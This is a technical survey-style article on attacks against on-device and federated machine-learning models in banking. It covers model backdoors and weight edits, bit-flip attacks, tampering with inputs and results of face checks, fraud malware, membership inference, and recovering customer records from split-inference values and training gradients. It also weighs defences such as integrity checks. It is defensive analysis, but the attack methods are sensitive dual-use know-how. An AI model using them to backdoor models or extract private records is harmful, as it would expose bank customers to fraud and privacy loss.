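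On four standard image models, the older attack cut accuracy by 5.7 to 36.7 points, far more than its inventors had reported. False alarms from the trigger detector seem a likelier cause than the one Wei and colleagues suggest, which is that large models are more sensitive to the added parts. Those parts run beside the original layers and leave them unchanged. Wei and colleagues also built their own detector for a handwritten letter, which is a harder trigger than the icon used for the original accuracy figures. The 1.4-point loss is therefore better read as what a well-made detector can achieve than as what any attacker should expect.

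The older attack has a practical advantage against a face check because a person can hold a sign up to the camera. BARWM computes a separate pattern for each picture, so the attacker also needs a way to get that pattern into the image. BARWM borrows a hiding technique designed to survive printing and photography, but Wei and colleagues measured their success rates on digital images. An attacker who can insert digital images into a bank's check has other options, described below.

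Another method changes weights without any training. Huang and colleagues describe TYPHON, a 2026 attack whose developers include two of the survey's authors. It rebuilds a phone model in a form that allows changes, calculates harmful values for selected weights and writes them in. This can create a backdoor or simply worsen performance. THEMIS, the watermarking tool, also rewrites a few weights in a finished model, but for the owner's benefit. According to the survey, it is hard to find the weights that matter among so many and change them without spoiling the model's ordinary answers.

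A small model can be easy to alter. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examines the models that Apple builds into its operating systems. One of them helps choose how the phone presents suggestions, and its weight file is 208 bytes long. Overwriting 16 of those bytes, which hold four weights, reversed the model's answer for seven of eight test inputs and left the eighth undecided. The researchers saw no check of the weights when the model ran.

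This was not a financial model, and the researchers tested it on a virtual iPhone whose built-in restrictions they had removed. Their edit disappeared when they restarted the device. On a normal iPhone, the system's own models sit in a sealed area that ordinary software cannot change, but a bank's model comes with the bank's app and sits outside that area.

Some backdoors are present before the model reaches the phone. Huang and colleagues describe one that stays inactive until a developer compresses the full-precision model's weights to 8 bits. A bank could miss this backdoor if it tested the model its supplier delivered but not the compressed version it shipped.

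### Faults that flip bits in memory

An attacker can also change weights without writing to them. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge. Reading certain rows of a chip very rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until a bit flips. This effect, known as Rowhammer, lets a program change memory it has no permission to access.

Flipping one bit can greatly change a model's weight because of how computers store fractions. A standard 32-bit number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale, and 23 for the digits. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In an 8-bit model, a single flip can move a weight by at most half of its range, although such models often keep a few values at higher precision.

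Most attackers want to change a model subtly rather than break it. *BridgeHammer* (2026) describes OneFlip, a 2025 attack that can install a backdoor in some 32-bit models by flipping a single bit. *BridgeHammer* itself concerns chips whose main processor and graphics unit share memory, a design also common in phones.

According to *ROBBIN* (2026), earlier methods chose which bits to flip and assumed that the hardware could flip them. In practice, each memory chip has its own weak spots, and hammering the memory to flip one bit usually flips others nearby. An unwanted flip in a sign or exponent bit can ruin both the backdoor and the model. *ROBBIN* therefore proposes designing the backdoor around the flips that a particular device can produce, so an attack prepared for one phone would not simply carry over to another.

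Attackers can target a model's program code as well as its weights. In *Unveiling Single-Bit-Flip Attacks on DNN Executables*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for vulnerable bits in models compiled into program code. Compiling a model can make it harder to steal, but it still leaves the model vulnerable to bit flips.

A fraudster with full control of a phone can edit its memory directly, so they do not need to induce bit flips. The technique suits an attacker who can run a program on someone else's machine but cannot get past its permissions, for example on a branch server that also runs other software.

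### Altering the data before the model receives it

An unaltered model still gives wrong answers if it receives the wrong data. In *Beyond the Model*, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023) attacked the code that prepares a picture for the model, such as the code that rotates it or describes its size and format. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model except where the app passes the picture to it.

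Sang and colleagues collected 517 Android apps with local models. Of these, 320 used ML Kit, a Google library of ready-made functions such as face detection, and the researchers could insert their code into 261 of those 320 (81.56%). They then tried out a random selection of the altered apps, and in most of them the function no longer worked properly, whatever the input.

An impostor needs a bank's face check to work but to examine someone else's face, because breaking the check only inconveniences the bank and its customers. The most direct method is to replace the camera image. Software called a virtual camera feeds stored or generated video to an app as if it came from the lens. The app then prepares the false image correctly, and the genuine model scores it accurately.

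Such a feed also preserves small adversarial changes, because they no longer have to pass through the lens. Success rates measured on digital images therefore become more relevant. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* reports an average success rate of 66.6% across ten real apps for an attack that trained a substitute model on each app's outputs. Those apps did not necessarily check faces, though, and an impostor with a good fake video may not need an adversarial input.

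### False faces and imitated typing in bank fraud

In late 2024 the security company Group-IB described more than 1,100 attempts by criminals to pass an Indonesian financial institution's face check with AI-generated photos when applying for loans. The figure does not measure how often the attempts succeeded.

A fraudster needs a particular person's face to take over an existing account. GoldPickaxe, which Group-IB described in February 2024, was malware for iPhones and Android phones that posed as a Thai government service. It prompted victims to record their faces and photograph their identity documents, and it collected their text messages. Thai banks had begun requiring face checks for larger transfers in 2023. The Thai police said the criminals installed banking apps on their own phones and used the captured faces there.

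The criminals committed this fraud without altering a model. They needed only an app that could record video on the victim's phone, and they fed the false input into a phone they controlled. The malware did not need the face data that an iPhone stores for unlocking, because the victims supplied new recordings. Better protection for the bank's model file would not have made either step harder.

Behaviour checks have a similar weakness. Some banks monitor how a user types and touches the screen, partly to detect malware that operates a customer's phone by remote control. Such malware can be detectable because it pastes a whole account number at once or types with perfectly even timing. In October 2025 the security company ThreatFabric described Herodotus, Android banking malware that imitates human typing by entering text one character at a time, with random pauses of 0.3 to 3 seconds.

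These pauses should get past a check that only looks for inhuman speed, but they are less convincing as an imitation of a particular person. If they are spread evenly over that range, they average 1.65 seconds, and a ten-digit account number takes about 15 seconds to enter, which is slow for somebody who uses the app every week. A model that compares the typing with the customer's own history is more likely to detect the malware, at least until malware records and copies the customer's rhythm.

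In these cases the attacker controlled the phone. When a model sorts text messages, an outsider can choose its input by sending a message. Agyemang and colleagues tested Apple's model for sorting text messages in Indian English, which had classified all 20 of their sample messages correctly. After they inserted characters that are invisible on the screen, the model classified 13 of the messages differently.

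The researchers also wrote ten phishing messages. Without any tampering, the message models labelled eight or nine of them as transactional, the category for messages such as order updates and bank notices. These models sort advertising from other messages and were not built to detect fraud. The samples are tiny, and the researchers recorded only the labels, not where a phone would have put the messages. Still, a bank should not treat such a label as evidence that a message is genuine.

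### Changing the result

The result of a face check may be a single score, or just "passed". If the app compares the score with the threshold itself, someone who controls the app can change the threshold, skip the comparison or replace the result. If the app sends the score to the bank, they can change it before it leaves the device.

Huang and colleagues include the model's outputs among what a defender must protect from tampering, but none of the five attack categories in their survey covers changing an output. This is probably because changing an output is ordinary app tampering, which security researchers have studied for years under other names, but for a bank the output is still part of the AI check.

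Encrypting the connection to the server does not protect a result that the attacker changes before encryption. A digital signature from the app does not help either, because an app under the attacker's control will sign a false score. The server can send a fresh random number with each request and require it in the reply. This prevents an attacker from resending an old, genuine result, but it shows only that the reply is new, not that the result is correct.

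### The fraudster's own phone and the victim's phone

Huang and colleagues consider it realistic that an attacker can alter a model on a phone they control, but much less realistic that the attacker can control the input, because the user normally does that. In account opening and lending, however, the applicant may be the attacker and would then control the input as well. The table lists what an attacker could gain from each kind of tampering.

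| What the attacker alters | On their own phone | On a victim's phone |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A check that accepts a false identity or a forged document | A face login that opens for the attacker; a scam warning that stays silent |
| Input | An account or loan in a stranger's name; access to a stranger's account | Remote-controlled payments that look like the customer's own |
| Result | A "passed" for a check that failed or never ran | A hidden warning, or a local login that succeeds without the right face |

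A fraudster has little reason to put a backdoor in the model on their own phone. A backdoor uses a trigger so that the model behaves normally for everybody else, and nobody else uses this phone. Changing the model's result is simpler. A false camera feed has the further advantage of working even if the bank asks for the video and repeats the check on its server.

A backdoor makes more sense on a victim's phone, but the attacker has to get it there. Phones normally prevent one app from changing another app's private files. Li and colleagues mention two exceptions: apps that keep a model in shared storage, and apps that download one over a connection an attacker can intercept. Otherwise the victim has to install an altered copy of the app, typically from an unofficial store. Sang and colleagues also assume that the victim installs an altered copy.

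An attacker who can persuade a customer to install a fake banking app can usually have the app steal the password. Altering a model gives the attacker little more, except that it is harder to detect. Li and colleagues submitted their 54 altered apps to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many virus scanners, and none of the scanners flagged them. In *MalModel*, Hua, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid ordinary malware inside the weights of models. The attack worked in 24 of 58 apps, and VirusTotal again found nothing.

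A backdoor would be most valuable in a model that honest companies distribute themselves. Sun and colleagues found one supplier's liveness model in 81 apps. An attacker who altered that model before delivery would not have to trick any customers, because signed updates would install the altered file on their phones as genuine.

### What file signatures and integrity checks can detect

The basic tool for detecting altered files is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from all the bytes in a file. The developer signs the hash with a private key. Anyone can then check the file against the signature, but an attacker who changes the file cannot produce a valid signature for it without that key.

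Checking whether a model has changed works equally well against an added branch, retrained weights and 16 changed bytes, because it does not depend on recognising what is harmful about a change. Virus scanners do depend on that, which is probably why they found nothing. Android also requires a signature on the whole app, so anyone who repackages a banking app has to sign it with a different key. Of the protections in the apps that Li and colleagues tested, only checks for repackaging stopped the attack.

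Huang and colleagues describe MMGuard, a tool that adds model protection to existing apps. It compares the model's hash with the expected one at startup and ensures that the model produces useful output only with a key derived from the right app. It worked on 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to the model's setup time. A bank could accept that delay once per session, though it is longer than the 300 milliseconds that Alipay allowed for an entire request.

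The check's main weakness is that it runs on the phone. This may be good enough on a victim's phone, where the operating system protects the genuine app from other apps, but fraudsters can remove the check on their own phones or make it always succeed. The bank's server would need evidence from outside the app, which remote attestation is meant to provide.

A check at startup also misses bit flips and direct edits made later in memory, because it covers only the file as the app loads it. The app could check the weights again before each use, but this would add some delay and use some battery power. Apple's sealed system area has a similar gap, since the phone verifies the seal only when it starts.

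Models that learn on the phone are supposed to change their weights. Agyemang and colleagues found 11 Apple model files marked as updatable in this way. Checking such a model against a fixed hash would reject every legitimate update. The app would have to record a new hash after each update, and an attacker who could trigger that step could get a harmful change approved.

A hash of the model file also covers only that file, so it would miss the altered preparation code in the attack by Sang and colleagues. A check of the whole app's signature should catch that change. Neither check detects a virtual camera that feeds video to the bank's app, or malware like Herodotus that types into it, because the app and its model can be exactly the files that the bank released.

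## Recovering customer data from a device or its model

Malware that operates a banking app can usually also read what the customer sees in it, and analytics on the phone gives it more data to read. *Empowering Edge Intelligence* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists data privacy among the defining characteristics of on-device models, which is right for data in transit but not for data on a compromised phone. A model can also reveal information about people who have never used that phone.

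### What a check leaves on the phone

During an account-opening check, the phone handles video of the customer's face, a photo of an identity document, the name and document number that a model reads from the photo, the intermediate values that the models compute, and perhaps a log of how the customer typed. A well-written app deletes most of this data immediately, but some apps leave the photo in a temporary folder or write the document number to a diagnostic log.

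An assistant built on a language model also keeps a chat history, which may contain the customer's questions and the balances and payments that the app added so that the model could answer them. In addition, the model caches two lists of numbers, the key and the value, for each token (a short piece of text) so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token.

The cache stores numbers rather than readable words, but a fixed calculation produces those numbers from the text. An attacker with a copy of the model can therefore run candidate words through it and see which ones reproduce the stored numbers. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* lists leaks from this cache among the threats that access controls can reduce. An attacker who can read the phone's memory would probably look for the chat history first.

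The table shows what three of the attacker profiles could access on somebody else's phone. Software control here means control of the operating system or the banking app itself, not just of another app.

| Data | Query access | Software control | Device capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face and document images | No | During the check, and later if the app keeps them | If the app keeps them and the thief can decrypt the storage |
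| Extracted fields, behaviour logs | No | While they exist | On the same conditions |
| Intermediate values | Only if the app outputs them | While the model runs | Rarely, because they are in temporary memory |
| Chat history | Only if the assistant repeats it | Yes | If the thief can decrypt the storage |
| Language-model cache | No | While the conversation is open | Only if the app saves it |
| Traces of training records in the model | Yes, through its answers | Yes, also through its weights | Yes, with a readable copy of the model |

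Laboratory access mainly adds data inside protected chips, where little of this material is ever stored.

Most of these leaks could happen in any app, with or without an AI model. A photo in an unprotected folder is equally exposed whether a model or a person was going to read it. The criminals behind GoldPickaxe got images of their victims' faces by asking for them, and the login flaws Ostorlab measured in banking apps don't depend on a model either.

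AI analytics creates customer data that would not otherwise exist, such as typing logs and face embeddings. A thief with a face embedding could match the customer against another database built with the same model, even without a photo. The last row of the table shows a different kind of leak, in which a model on one person's phone can expose another customer's data. Only two of the 17 attack papers in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* concern data privacy.

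### How a model reveals who was in its training data

A model usually fits the records it learned from slightly better than new ones, and membership inference exploits this difference. In the basic test, the attacker runs a person's record through the model and compares the loss, a measure of the model's error, with a threshold τ:

loss = −ln(p); guess "in the training data" if loss < τ

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A confident correct answer means a low loss.

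Suppose a lender trains a model only on customers who have defaulted, to predict whether a defaulter will resume paying within 90 days. Debt collectors use the model on their phones, and somebody copies it. An attacker who knows Anna's age, income and loan size wants to find out whether she has ever defaulted. The attacker doesn't know whether she resumed paying, which would already reveal that she had defaulted. Without that outcome, the attacker can't calculate p, the probability the model assigns to the true outcome, and uses the model's confidence in its own prediction instead.

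For similar people outside the training data, the model's confidence is typically 80%, which gives a loss of 0.22. For Anna it is 97%, which gives a loss of 0.03. This is below the attacker's threshold of 0.1, so the attacker concludes that Anna's record was in the training data. Everyone in that data had defaulted, so Anna must have defaulted too.

The attacker could be wrong, because the model may be confident about Anna only because her case is easy to predict. A stronger version, the likelihood-ratio attack, corrects for this. The attacker trains many reference models on similar data, half with Anna's record and half without it, and checks which half the real model's confidence resembles more. This takes more computing and a supply of similar records. The usual version also requires the attacker to know the correct answer for Anna's record, which would already reveal the secret.

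What membership in a training dataset reveals depends on whose records it contains. An ordinary lending model is trained on customers who repaid and customers who did not, so membership shows only that a person once borrowed from that lender.

### Results on financial records

*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) introduced the attack and reported median accuracies on retail purchase data of 94% for models built with Google's service and 74% for those built with Amazon's. But an attack with high accuracy can still produce many false alarms. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) calculate that in one of the purchase tests the attack wrongly flagged about 32% of the people who were not in the training data.

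Researchers now prefer to report the share of training-set members that an attack identifies while wrongly flagging only 1% or 0.1% of non-members. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) connects this measure with the test in European data-protection law of whether an attacker is reasonably likely to single somebody out.

Two papers report membership inference attacks on financial records. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *TabPATE*, attacked TabPFN, a ready-made model for tables. A bank supplies TabPFN with past records and their known outcomes alongside each new case, rather than training it on the bank's own data. The attack looks for a person in those supplied records. Cheng and Bahmani (2025), in *Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data*, attacked a generator of artificial customer records,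 which a bank might share in place of real ones. Random guessing would find 1% of members in each row below.

| Records | Target | Attack | Members found at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (1,000) | TabPFN | Sees only the predicted class | 1.7% |
| German Credit (1,000) | TabPFN | Likelihood ratio | 4.7% and 10.9% in two tests |
| Bank Marketing (45,211) | Model of the same kind | Likelihood ratio | 8.6% |
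| Credit-card clients (30,000) | Generator | Trained attack model | 5.7% |
| Credit-card clients, smaller training set | Generator | Trained attack model | 94.4% |

Across five datasets, a simple threshold on loss or confidence found 2.6% of members, and the likelihood-ratio attack found 9.9%. Elsewhere in the paper, Wahdany and colleagues report an average of 17.3% for the likelihood-ratio attack, but that average is raised considerably by a vehicle dataset, on which the attack found 64.3% of members.

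The 94.4% figure is more useful as a warning about small training sets than as a realistic estimate. Cheng and Bahmani's paper, a course project, assumed that the attacker had the generator and already knew whether each of a fifth of the records was in the training data. When the full dataset was used for training and false alarms were limited to 0.1%, the attack did no better than chance.

*Training data membership inference via Gaussian process meta-modeling* (2025) reports a higher figure for fraud detection, identifying 60% of training-set members at a 1% false-alarm rate on card-fraud data. This figure also calls for caution, because the attack judged batches of transactions instead of single people, and the test had only 40 non-member batches, too few to measure a 1% error rate.

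The model in that test was a set of decision trees, a common choice for financial data in tables. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) also found that its attack beat earlier ones on trees trained on purchase data. Those trees were right only about 53% of the time on new data, so the result is weak evidence of how the attack would perform on a model good enough for a lender to use.

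### How much an attacker can conclude

Even a 1% false-alarm rate produces many mistakes when most of the people tested are not in the data. Jebreel and colleagues use this formula for the share of flagged people who really are members:

precision = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

In this formula, p is the share of tested people who are in the data, TPR is the share of members the attack correctly flags, and FPR is the share of non-members it wrongly flags. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are in a default dataset. With a TPR of 9.9%, the attack flags 99 members and 90 non-members, so 52% of the people it flags are in the dataset. With the simple threshold, that share is 22%. If only 100 of the 10,000 are in the dataset, the share is 9% even for the stronger attack.

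Jebreel and colleagues conclude that membership inference is a weak threat. They required an attack to be practical to run, to reach 95% precision when 10% of the people tested were in the training data, and to work on a competitive model that had not merely memorised that data. None of the 13 attacks they reviewed met all three conditions. Many of the published tests used models that had memorised a great deal. In a test on credit data, for example, the model was 92.1% accurate on its training records and 75.1% accurate on new ones.

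Their criticism of the tests is convincing, but 95% precision is a standard for proving something about a particular person. A debt-relief scammer doesn't need that much precision and would use a list on which only half the people had defaulted.

Average attack accuracy can also understate the risk to some people. In *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) used clinical records to attack newer models of TabPFN's type. The attack's accuracy approached 100% for the most exposed record, compared with 50% for guessing. With a large, well-trained lending model, this attack probably poses little risk to an ordinary borrower, but it may pose more to a borrower with a very unusual record.

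Models of this type need the supplied records, or unprotected representations of them, whenever they make a prediction, as Alrawajfeh and colleagues point out. A lender that put such a model on customers' phones would therefore be sending data about other customers to each phone, and an attacker might not need membership inference.

### Sending intermediate values instead of a picture

Split processing is a compromise between running a model on the phone and running it on a server. The phone runs the first layers of the network and sends the resulting numbers to a server, which runs the rest. The original picture never leaves the phone, and the numbers look meaningless to a person.

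They still carry much of the picture. If F stands for the layers on the phone and h for the values it sends, an attacker can search for a picture x′ that produces nearly the same values:

minimise ‖F(x′) − h‖²

*Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) describes this search and a second approach, which trains another network to turn the values back into a picture. The attacker could be someone who intercepts the values or, as *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) notes, a server operator who analyses them beyond the agreed purpose. Ordinary connection encryption protects against the interceptor but not the operator, who must receive the values in readable form.

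Dong, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks*, used the second approach to rebuild pictures without training on any real photos. They assumed that the attacker knows the layers on the phone, which is reasonable for an app that anyone can install. They divided those layers into blocks and trained a small network to undo each block in turn, using 10,000 artificial images derived from statistics stored in the model. To check a rebuilt picture, they ran it through the original layers and compared the resulting values with the original ones.

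The method rebuilt recognisable photos from the output of ResNet-50, a common image model, after 42 convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns. On another model, the detail recovered depended on where the model was split. After five blocks, even small knobs on a piece of equipment were visible. After 15, mainly outlines, colours and shapes remained, and after the final layer, only the dominant colour did.

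These were everyday photos. Dong and colleagues used faces in one experiment, but they inverted a network that generates faces, which is a different task from rebuilding a customer's selfie. *DecoyFace* (2026) is closer to a bank's face check. It concludes from later attacks that intermediate values are enough to recover identifiable faces in split face recognition. One of those attacks did not need the model's weights. A bank should therefore protect the intermediate values from a face check as carefully as the selfie, including when an outside supplier runs the server.

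Document checks are harder to judge because the useful information is small print. The test photos were 224 pixels wide. On an identity card filling that width, letters two millimetres tall would be about five pixels high, so even the original would be hard to read. An attacker could recover more from a document reader that works on enlarged crops, especially if the split came early. Outlines and colours alone would reveal the type of document but probably not its number.

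Adding noise to the values gives poor protection for the accuracy it loses. When Dong and colleagues added enough noise to lower the model's accuracy by about 20%, the rebuilt images were still clearly recognisable. Randomly setting some values to zero preserved more accuracy but hid the images less well.

### Collecting less, deleting early and giving coarser answers

Collecting less data helps against every attacker profile because there is less to steal. Apple's scam check, for example, discards its inputs immediately. Banks can't discard identity records this quickly, since anti-money-laundering rules generally require them to keep the records for years. But they can store the records on their own servers, and the app can delete the phone's copy once the server has confirmed receipt.

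Collecting less training data should mean collecting fewer details about each person rather than including fewer people. Wahdany and colleagues found that datasets with more columns tended to leak more, and the generator that Cheng and Bahmani attacked leaked far more when trained on fewer records. A lender that halved the number of customers in its training data could make the remaining ones easier to identify.

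Deleting data early gives an attacker less time to find it, but malware already on the phone can copy a selfie while the check is running. Backups and crash reports may also preserve what the app deletes. Deleting a customer's record from the lender's database does not change a model already trained on it. The lender would have to retrain the model without that record and replace it on every phone, and it could not recall copies that attackers had already made.

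Encrypted storage protects data well against a thief with a locked phone, but much less against malware on an unlocked one, because the app has to decrypt the data to use it, as it does with a model file.

Less detailed outputs can make membership inference much harder. In tests by Wahdany and colleagues, returning only the predicted class, without probabilities, reduced the share of members found from 9.9% to 1.4%. An attacker who could add wrongly labelled copies of a person's record to the supplied data still found 29.7% of members without seeing any probabilities, but would have little opportunity to do this if the lender added only verified loans.

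The larger problem is that an attacker on a phone can read the probabilities before the app hides them, as Ren and colleagues could in most of the apps they reused. Differential privacy avoids this by limiting what the model learns about any one person, but it usually makes the model less accurate. Without it, a lender whose model was trained only on defaulters would do better to keep the model on a server, where the lender can round the probabilities and limit the number of queries.

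## Recovering customer data from shared training updates

The updates that participants exchange while training a shared model can reveal complete customer records, although the finished model usually reveals little about an ordinary customer. Banks have good reason to train together. As Panth and Nigam (2026) explain in *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection*, launderers spread payments across many banks so that each bank sees only an unremarkable fragment, while privacy law restricts how banks can pool customer data. Federated learning lets each bank keep its records and share updates computed from them, but an attacker can sometimes reverse that calculation to recover the records.

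### One round of federated learning

Suppose three banks train a fraud model together. A central server sends each bank the current weights. Each bank trains the model on its own records for a while and returns the new weights. The server then averages them, giving more influence to banks with more records:

w = (n₁/n) · w₁ + (n₂/n) · w₂ + (n₃/n) · w₃

Here w₁ is the first bank's version of the weights, n₁ is its number of records, and n is the total for all three. If the banks have 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000 records, and return values of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80 for one weight, its new value is 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.56. The server sends out the averaged model and the next round begins. Phones can train a model in the same way, but there may be millions of them, and any one phone may take part only once.

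This method is called federated averaging. In a simpler variant, each participant computes a single gradient on a batch of its records and sends that instead. If a bank takes only one training step, its weights change by the gradient times a fixed step size, so a server that knows the step size can recover the gradient from the change in weights. Most of the attacks below target single gradients.

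Researchers usually assume an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the procedure but analyses everything it receives. A dishonest server also tampers with the model it sends out. Either could be controlled by a technology supplier, a rival bank or an intruder.

### Why an update can contain a record

The first layer of many neural networks computes z = Wx + b, where x is the customer's record. Each row of W holds one neuron's weights, and the matching entry of b is the bias that the neuron adds to its weighted sum.

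Training requires the gradient for every weight and every bias. Because the bias goes straight into z, its gradient equals the effect of z on the model's error. Each weight multiplies one entry of the record first, so its gradient is that same effect times the entry. For neuron i:

∂L/∂bᵢ = ∂L/∂zᵢ and ∂L/∂Wᵢ = (∂L/∂zᵢ) · x

Take a borrower with an income of 42,000, who uses 90% of their credit limit and has missed two payments. The lender stores this as (4.2, 0.9, 2). If the bias gradient of one neuron is 0.3, its weight gradient is 0.3 times the record, or (1.26, 0.27, 0.6). The server receives both gradients and divides one by the other:

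(1.26, 0.27, 0.6) / 0.3 = (4.2, 0.9, 2)

This division gives the server the borrower's exact record and takes almost no computing power. It fails only if the bias gradient is zero, which happens when a ReLU, a common type of neuron, receives a negative z and outputs zero. The server can then try another neuron.

### What averaging over many records changes

Participants normally average the gradient over a batch of records. Suppose the batch also contains a second borrower, (3.0, 0.4, 0), whose bias gradient at the same neuron is 0.1. The averaged weight gradient is (0.78, 0.155, 0.3) and the averaged bias gradient is 0.2. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient now gives (3.9, 0.775, 1.5), which is a mixture of the two borrowers. This mixture is easy to spot because the number of missed payments must be a whole number, but other mixtures could look like real customers.

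Gradient-matching attacks take a different approach. The attacker invents a batch of records, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them until it resembles the real one:

minimise over x′: distance between g(x′, y′) and g(x, y)

Here g(x, y) is the gradient the server received, x′ is the invented batch, and y′ is the set of outcomes for that batch, such as "repaid" or "defaulted". The attacker often estimates y′ beforehand.

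This attack worked well on photos before anyone adapted it to financial tables, which mix numbers with categories such as job type. *TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) lets each category take fractional values during the search and chooses the most likely category at the end. It also runs the search many times from different starting points and combines the results. An attacker can't tell whether a reconstructed record is right by looking at it, the way they could with a photo, but values that most runs agree on are usually correct.

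The table shows the share of values in the German Credit records that an honest-but-curious server recovered when it had to estimate the outcomes. A number counts as recovered if it is close enough to the original. The earlier attack was designed for images, and the guesses are based on how common each value is in the dataset.

| Records in the batch | TabLeak | Earlier attack | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
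| 1 | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| 8 | 97% | 95% | 52% |
| 16 | 92% | 78% | 55% |
| 32 | 82% | 69% | 57% |
| 64 | 74% | 67% | 59% |
| 128 | 72% | 64% | 61% |

With a batch of 128 records, the attack is only 11 percentage points more accurate than guessing. But the attacker can run it several times and keep only the values on which the runs agree. Even at this batch size, in the quarter of values on which the runs agreed most, 97% of the categories and 78% of the numbers were right. The 97% overstates what the attacker learns if some of those categories are shared by nearly all applicants, since a guess would also get them right.

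The size of the network greatly affected how much data could be recovered. With batches of 32, Vero and colleagues recovered 99.8% of the values from a network with three layers of 400 neurons, but did no better than guessing against a linear model. The large network predicted credit risk with 79.4% accuracy, slightly below the 80.9% of a much smaller one, so a lender using it would have leaked more data for no gain in accuracy. The linear model reached 73.0%, not much better than approving everybody, since 70% of the applicants in this dataset are good risks.

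Federated averaging is harder to attack because the server receives only the combined effect of several training steps, but it is still far from safe. For participants with 32 records each, the recovery rate on German Credit fell from 96% after one pass through the records to 84–86% after ten. These tests used a differently configured attack in which the attacker knew the outcomes, so the rates aren't comparable with those in the table.

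Attacks also weaken as training progresses. On census data, TabLeak's recovery rate fell from 79% to 65% over 15 passes, compared with 58% for guessing. This decline gives participants little protection, because the server can attack the first round.

### Recovering whole batches exactly

Later attacks return to division and get around the mixing. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) starts with neurons that respond to only one record in the batch. Division recovers that record exactly. The server then uses its copy of the model to calculate what the record contributed to all the other gradients, and subtracts that contribution.

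In the example above, suppose the server has already recovered the first borrower's record from another neuron. That borrower's share of the averaged gradients is (0.63, 0.135, 0.3) and 0.15. Subtracting it leaves (0.15, 0.02, 0) and 0.05, and dividing the first three numbers by the last gives (3.0, 0.4, 0), the second borrower's record. Each recovered record can expose others in this way. To find a record's outcome, the server tries every possibility and keeps the one that reproduces the observed gradient. If none does, the candidate was a mixture of records and the server discards it.

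Only one dataset in the tests was a table of numbers rather than images, and it held measurements from phone motion sensors. From this dataset, an honest-but-curious server recovered every record in a batch of 64, 47.5% of a batch of 128 and 11.5% of a batch of 256. The results depended heavily on the data. In batches of 128, the attack recovered 95% of a set of everyday photos but less than 2% of a set of handwritten digits. The attack tended to find unusual images first. If the same is true of loan records, borrowers with unusual records would be the most exposed.

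A dishonest server can recover much more data. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered all of the sensor records in batches of up to 512 by adjusting the biases so that many neurons responded to only a few records. They used a batch of similar data to choose the settings.

*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that requires only the range of possible values, not similar data. The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias. Each neuron then responds to all records above its threshold, so the difference between two neighbouring neurons' updates depends only on the records between their thresholds. In each round, the server moves the thresholds closer together where records remain mixed. An algebraic test confirms when only one record lies between two thresholds.

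The attack by Diana and colleagues recovered all 2,048 census income records of one participant in 11 training rounds, including the incomes the model was supposed to predict. An earlier attack of this kind needed 20 rounds and could not always tell real records from mixtures of records. Diana and colleagues assume that the participant uses the same records in every round and never checks the model it receives. A bank that takes part in every round fits the first assumption better than a phone does. A phone is a more suitable target for the method of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, which needs only one round.

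All of these attacks targeted neural networks. Decision trees have no weight gradients to divide, so the recovery rates above don't apply to them. Trees can still leak data in other ways. For example, according to *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026), explanations released with a model's predictions can help with membership inference.

### When institutions hold different columns

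In vertical federated learning, the participants hold different columns of data about the same customers, whereas in the earlier cases each held complete records of different customers. A bank might have default records, while a payment app has the same customers' spending data. The app's part of the model turns spending data into a number for each customer, and the bank combines this with its own data to predict default. To train the app's part, the bank sends back a gradient for each customer.

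The app can use that gradient to infer the outcome, an attack called label inference. In the simplest design, the model adds the two partners' numbers and converts the total into a probability of default, p. The gradient for the app is then p − y, where y is 1 for a customer who defaulted and 0 for one who repaid. If the model predicts 0.2, the app receives −0.8 for a defaulter and 0.2 for someone who repaid. Since p is between 0 and 1, the gradient is negative only for defaulters, so its sign identifies every one of them, regardless of batch size.

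The bank can hide the gradient's sign by passing the app's number through further layers of its own. The gradient's size may still reveal the outcome, because defaults are rare and the model's predictions are further off when they happen, as the 0.8 and 0.2 illustrate. *LEA* (2026) lists earlier attacks that score customers by the size or direction of the gradient, and adds one that tries out possible assignments of outcomes.

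In feature inference, the attacker is usually the partner that knows the outcomes, according to *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024). This partner wants the other partner's columns and can often work them out from the finished model's predictions. The simple fraud model described earlier was a logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring. If such a model gives a probability of 65%, the bank can work back to a total of about 0.6. If the bank's own columns account for 0.2, the app's must account for 0.4. If the app supplied only one feature, with a weight of 0.8, that feature's value was 0.5 for this customer.

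One prediction is not enough to determine two unknown features. But *Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Rassouli, Varasteh and Gündüz, 2022) shows that an attacker with enough predictions can recover a single unknown feature even if they know only whether each weight is positive or negative. *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extended the attack to neural networks and collections of decision trees by combining many predictions.

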